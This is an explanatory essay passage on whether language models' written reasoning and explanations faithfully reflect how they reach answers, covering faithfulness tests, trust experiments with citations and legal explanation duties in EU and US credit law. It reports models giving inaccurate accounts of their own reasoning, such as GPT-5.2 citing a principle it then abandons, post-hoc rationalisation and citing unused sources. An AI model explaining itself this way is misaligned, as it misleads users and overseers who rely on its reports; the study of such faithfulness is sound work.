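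Other tests keep the question the same and change the model's written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced several of these in 2023. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with a newer test that changes the model itself. The last column of the table below gives one way each test can mislead.

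| Test | Result that counts as faithful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short, or replace it with dots | The answer changes | The model used the steps but could also have answered without them |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer changes | The model used the steps, noticed the mistake and corrected it |
| Reword the opening steps without changing their meaning | The answer stays the same | The model ignored the steps altogether |
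| Train the model to forget the knowledge in one step | The answer changes | The training damaged other knowledge as well |

Cutting the reasoning short has the same weakness as deleting Rule 009 when a second rule supports the same answer, because the answer can stay the same even if the model was using the part that was removed. A model that ignores its reasoning would pass the rewording test and fail the test with the inserted mistake, so the tests are bound to disagree sometimes.

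Sun and colleagues trained three small models to do better on one test, then scored them on the others to measure how far the tests agree. If the tests measured a single quality, training for one should have improved scores on the rest. Among the four tests that edit the text (cutting it short and replacing it with dots count separately), scores on another test rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Training for the forgetting test raised scores on other tests more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. An improvement on just one of the editing tests is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness in general.

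The tests also agree poorly with human judgments. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares them with human labels on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. On logic questions, the test that inserts a mistake scored between 6.1 and 29.6, depending on the model, and the test that removes steps scored between −7.6 and 15.2. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a re-analysis of the same benchmark, reports that automatic detection fails when the model's answer is wrong, which is when users most need it. The human labels are not a reliable standard either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, people can't see how a model reached its answer and may be judging whether the text seems convincing.

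How much a model depends on the reasoning it writes out also varies with the difficulty of the question. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model decide whether requests to a music assistant were harmful. They inserted flawed steps halfway through its reasoning and tracked an internal signal associated with safety. The flawed steps changed this signal briefly in easy cases and for several steps in hard ones.

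The hard cases were, by definition, those in which inserted errors made the answers worse, so the text was expected to matter there. The lasting change in the signal is separate evidence that the model had incorporated the flawed steps. This fits the point about limited rounds, that a model relies on its notes when a problem is too hard to solve without them, but results from one small model and two sets of invented requests can't establish a general rule.

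### Whether an explanation predicts the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They avoid planting hints or errors, arguing that capable models will stop being misled by hints and that tests relying on them will then have nothing to measure.

They took seven datasets about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and formed 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two or so details. A model answered the first case and explained itself. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, both with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

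(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. Their explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

A model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The explanations evidently contained something specific to the model that wrote them. If models only recited general theories, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, another model's explanations should have helped just as much.

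Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations did harm by leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

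A high score would still not prove that an explanation is faithful. For example, Rule 009 correctly predicts Program B's answers, although Program B never applies it. The test measures whether an explanation matches a pattern in the model's behaviour. That is often what a user wants to know, but someone repairing the model needs to know what produces the pattern.

### Comparing the text with internal activity

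In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They had five models answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. They identified the features active at the point of answering in both runs, removed them from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

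Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, especially in the middle to late layers of the network, while removing the same number of other features hardly changed it. But an above-median overlap between the two runs raised the chance of an above-median effect by only about 8 per cent. Some features that strongly affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

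The method shows that the model draws on some of the same internal concepts whether or not it writes out its reasoning. It doesn't show that the model relied on the written reasoning to reach its answers, because Wang and colleagues included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without it. The model may not have needed the text for those questions.

### Training models to report their own computations

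Developers often train models on whether the final result is good, which gives little reason to expect the written reasoning to be faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines a driving system that describes the road, justifies a manoeuvre and then plans a path. It compares versions of the system before and after a round of training that rewarded better driving. In a sample of 200 scenes, the planned path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

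Foutter and colleagues then built a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether each step of the reasoning was consistent with the scene, the other steps and the planned path. Using Pinocchio's scores as a reward made the driving system 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in a scene as a leading system. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, since a system could write a consistent account while choosing its path some other way.

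A more direct approach is to run experiments on a model and train it to report the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether its answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. The copy learned to predict these results for questions that had not yet been tested.

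| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of changing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Each figure is the share of predictions that were exactly right. For the last column, the researchers ran the model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some internal values with those from a sentence about Rome, and asked for a prediction of the model's new output. The untrained model did badly with hints because it predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, when it actually changed in about half.

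Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that training can bring out. It also makes the method more promising than training one model to write convincing explanations for another. Zhou and colleagues saw gains of a similar kind when they used removal tests to train models to report whether a user's suggestion had affected them.

These reports are still predictions, not readings from a log. The trained copy describes the original model, and training may have made the copy behave differently. It was also wrong about one hint in six, and a user can't tell which reports are wrong without running the experiment. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking such reports against experiments when the stakes are high. Each report also covers only the question asked. A correct report that removing the hint would change the answer doesn't explain how the model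 used the hint to choose that answer.

### A model that translates and a solver that derives

Another way to get a dependable explanation is to give the language model less of the work. In a hybrid system, the model translates a question into formal logic, and a solver derives the answer from the translation. The derivation can be as faithful as any other solver's log, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the translation.

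Suppose the laboratory has a written policy that staff may enter only if they have completed the safety course. A user asks whether Mara, a staff member who has completed it, may enter. The model translates the policy as "if a staff member has completed the course, they may enter," and the solver applies this rule to Mara and derives that she may. But the policy requires the course without saying that completing it is enough. The answer therefore doesn't follow from the policy, even though every step in the log is valid and faithful.

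Post-rationalisation can also occur when the model translates the policy for the solver. If training has already made "yes" the likely answer, the model may add a premise that the policy doesn't contain, such as a rule that all staff may enter during working hours. The solver would then derive "yes" from that premise. The risk grows if the system keeps asking for new translations until the solver reaches a conclusion, because this selects translations for producing an answer rather than for accuracy.

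The hybrid makes such errors easier to find. The extra premise has to appear among the formulas, where a reader can compare it with the policy. In ordinary written reasoning, an influence on the answer may not appear in the text at all. A tester can also check the derivation and the translation separately. Deleting a formula and rerunning the solver shows whether the derivation depends on that formula. Changing "only if" to "if" in the policy and asking for a new translation shows whether the formulas depend on what the policy says.

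*FaithformBench* (2026) tests the translation of single steps of mathematical reasoning into formulas. It started with 3,400 worked solutions that experts had checked, kept the 1,179 without errors and mapped which steps depended on which. Because these solutions are correct, mistakes in translation are easier to isolate: if a step turns into a false formula, the translation is wrong.

A true formula is weaker evidence that the translation is right. A translator that turned every step into "1 = 1" would never produce a false formula, but it would preserve nothing of the argument. *FaithformBench* acknowledges a related problem, that a pathological translator could satisfy one of its definitions of faithfulness. A good test also has to check that incorrect steps become formulas that fail.

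Small error rates matter because a solver treats every formula as true. If a model translated each sentence correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would translate all ten sentences of a policy correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Some errors would make no difference to a particular answer. A reader could use the solver's log to find the formulas used in the derivation, and would then need to check only those against the original sentences and look for any exceptions that the translation left out.

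## What readers conclude from explanations and what the law requires

Most people who receive an explanation must rely on the text in front of them to decide how far to trust the answer. Some experiments measure acceptance, which is how readily people agree with a system or how highly they rate it. Others measure whether trust is well placed, meaning that people accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

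A study that records only how many answers users accept can't show whether explanations lead them to accept more wrong ones. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Without explanations, users accept 56 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 64 and 14. The study would show acceptance rising from 66 answers to 78, but not that users accepted four more wrong answers.

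### What persuaded auditors

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked twenty practising auditors to evaluate an expert system's output in a laboratory. Ye and Johnson compared three types of explanation: traces of the rules applied, justifications of the conclusions, and accounts of the system's strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes towards the system the most.

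The study measured acceptance, so it cannot show whether a good justification also led auditors to accept bad advice. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields it is also hard to tell whether people's trust is well placed.

The auditors were most persuaded by justifications, which is a problem for anyone who wants faithful explanations, because a justification need not report anything the program did. RIETO, for example, generates justifications for a lathe plan without reading the planner's trace.

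### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The researchers found the citations by running a web search on the finished answer, so no cited page could have influenced it. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got citations from this search. The other 87 got links picked at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

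Answers without citations had an average rating of 7.73. The average was 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. After they adjusted for differences between participants, valid citations raised the trust rating by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points below valid ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points higher than no citations. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so this difference could be due to chance. The true margin is probably wider, because the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent even though each participant gave about ten.

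Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. The researchers counted it as a check when someone held the mouse over a citation's number, which showed the page's web address. Of the 101 people given five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people given one.

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. When they checked a random citation, the average rating was 7.55, which was not significantly lower than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. They also did not rate later answers lower after checking a random citation, although finding an irrelevant source is a good reason to be more careful with the next answer.

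These ratings measure acceptance, and the researchers did not record which answers were right. The random links were no evidence of correctness either, because ChatGPT had written the answers before anyone attached a link. A participant who rated an answer lower because its source was irrelevant had noticed a real fault in the citation but may have distrusted a correct answer.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

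*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measures well-placed trust by recording reliance on right and wrong answers separately. Explanations made people rely more on both. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

The result is evidence against some researchers' hope that explanations would help users spot wrong answers, at least when language models write the explanations. The hope was based on the idea that a bad answer should need a bad argument. But according to the study, a language model's explanation describes why the answer is correct, which is not necessarily why the model gave it. A model that can argue convincingly for a right answer can often argue convincingly for a wrong one.

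Sources may work better because a reader can compare them with the answer. This helps only if people check, and participants in the citation experiment checked about one answer in ten. But they had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so people with more at stake might check more often.

Readers cannot tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one that reads the same, as with Programs A and B. Someone else therefore has to make sure explanations are faithful, and for some decisions the law gives that duty to the organisation making the decision.

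### The procedure "actually applied" in the EU

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator said CK had failed an automated credit check by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was good. The score alone therefore could not explain the refusal.

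The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling was unsure what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the court's press release. The German data protection site datenschutz-notizen quotes the full passage, which also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

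The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithfulness. The Court added that merely handing over an algorithm would not be intelligible enough, but that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company can find this out by changing an entry and rerunning the program.

That suggestion is weaker than the principle it illustrates, because changing the data does not show how the program used them. Program B would pass even though it never applies the rule it prints. The judgment does not settle whether a company that reports only such changes has described its procedure.

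If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

### The factors a US lender "actually considered"

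In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9* in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored".

The commentary is more precise than the EU judgment about what this involves. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and must cite every one that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant cannot see what a factor, such as the age of their car, has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

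Regulation B therefore requires faithfulness but not justification, the kind of explanation that did most to win over Ye and Johnson's auditors.

The rule also covers decisions that people make. If a loan officer decides, the reasons given must be factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If an application passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A printout of the score would accurately show how the application was scored, but not why it was refused.

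In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the circular says that lenders cannot excuse themselves by claiming their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 documents that day, and the National Consumer Law Center points out that the agency did not question the content of any of them in its notice.

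The withdrawal removed the agency's explicit statement about opaque technology but left the regulation and its commentary in place. The CFPB has since amended other parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programs, but none to the duty to give reasons.

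### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken", as AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems for assessing creditworthiness.

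The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR may do so for a fully automated credit refusal. Article 86 is likely to matter more when an employee makes the decision after seeing an AI system's output.

Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. An amending regulation (published on EUR-Lex) that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, it delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

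A person refused credit in late 2026 may not be able to use the Article 86 right to an explanation, which covers only high-risk systems. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its system does not count as high-risk until December 2027.

The amended Article 111 gives lenders a stronger argument, because it applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts a credit-scoring system in use today, and could do so beyond December 2027 if the design does not change significantly. The text does not state whether the article is meant to suspend the right to an explanation as well as the technical obligations.

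### One credit refusal explained three ways

Suppose a lender's program refuses a loan to an applicant called Ines. It learned from past loans how many points to award for each of four factors, and it refuses anyone with fewer than 60 points. No employee reviews the result.

| Factor | Ines | Average applicant who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 4 | 14 | 15 |
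| Payment history | 18 | 20 | 32 |
| Income | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Existing debt | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 52 | 61 | 77 |

The lender could send Ines any of these explanations:

- **A trace.** It lists the four factors with her points, the total of 52 and the pass mark of 60.
- **A reconstruction.** A separate program reads her file afterwards and writes that repayments would take 45 per cent of her income, and that borrowers who commit more than 40 per cent often fall behind. Both statements are true, but the scoring program never calculated this percentage.
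- **A list of citations.** A language model writes that the application does not meet the lender's criteria, and cites her credit report, the lending policy and a study of loan defaults.

The table applies each rule to the refusal, leaving aside the question of when Article 86 takes effect.

| Explanation | Regulation B | GDPR after C-203/22 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Yes, if the lender identifies the principal reasons | Probably, if the wording is plain | Only with an account of the program's role |
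| Reconstruction | No | No | Unclear |
| Citations | No | No | Probably not |

Under Regulation B, the lender must tell Ines which factors mattered most, not just that she scored too low. The commentary allows more than one way to identify them, including comparing her with applicants who just passed or with all applicants. In the first comparison, she lost 10 points on time at address and 2 on payment history, but in the second she lost 11 on time at address and 14 on payment history. The main reason therefore depends on which comparison the lender uses, and so does what Ines would try to improve.

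Regulation B requires the reasons to be factors that the program scored. It does not require every part of an explanation to come from the log, since the lender makes these comparisons after the program has produced its answer. A reconstruction that used one of these methods to choose only from the four factors could comply.

The one about repayments does not, because the program never scored the share of income that repayments would take. The instructions for Regulation B's sample forms, which the website CustomsMobile reprints, rule out even a near match. A lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

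The commentary also applies almost directly to the list of citations. Telling an applicant that the lender used a credit report does not count as a specific reason. If Ines's payment history was a principal reason, the lender has to name it in the letter.

The trace has the right content for the GDPR, but Ines may not understand what "4 points for time at address" means. The lender could add that she would have passed with the same finances if she had lived at her address longer, as long as that would have earned her at least eight more points. The judgment leaves unclear whether that sentence would be enough or whether she is also entitled to the points for each factor. A list of documents does not describe a procedure, and language models sometimes cite documents they did not use.

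The reconstruction fails the GDPR test because the program did not apply the argument about repayments. Ines could also waste time and money by acting on it. She might ask for a smaller loan, so that repayments take only 35 per cent of her income, but the program would still give her 52 points because it does not score the size of the loan.

The "main elements of the decision taken" in Article 86 most naturally means the elements that led to this decision, which would exclude the argument about repayments. But the article does not say "actually", so a lender could claim that the phrase also covers a sound summary of why the refusal was reasonable. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On this stricter view of the article's purpose, the reconstruction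 also fails, since Ines could refute every figure in it without changing the result.
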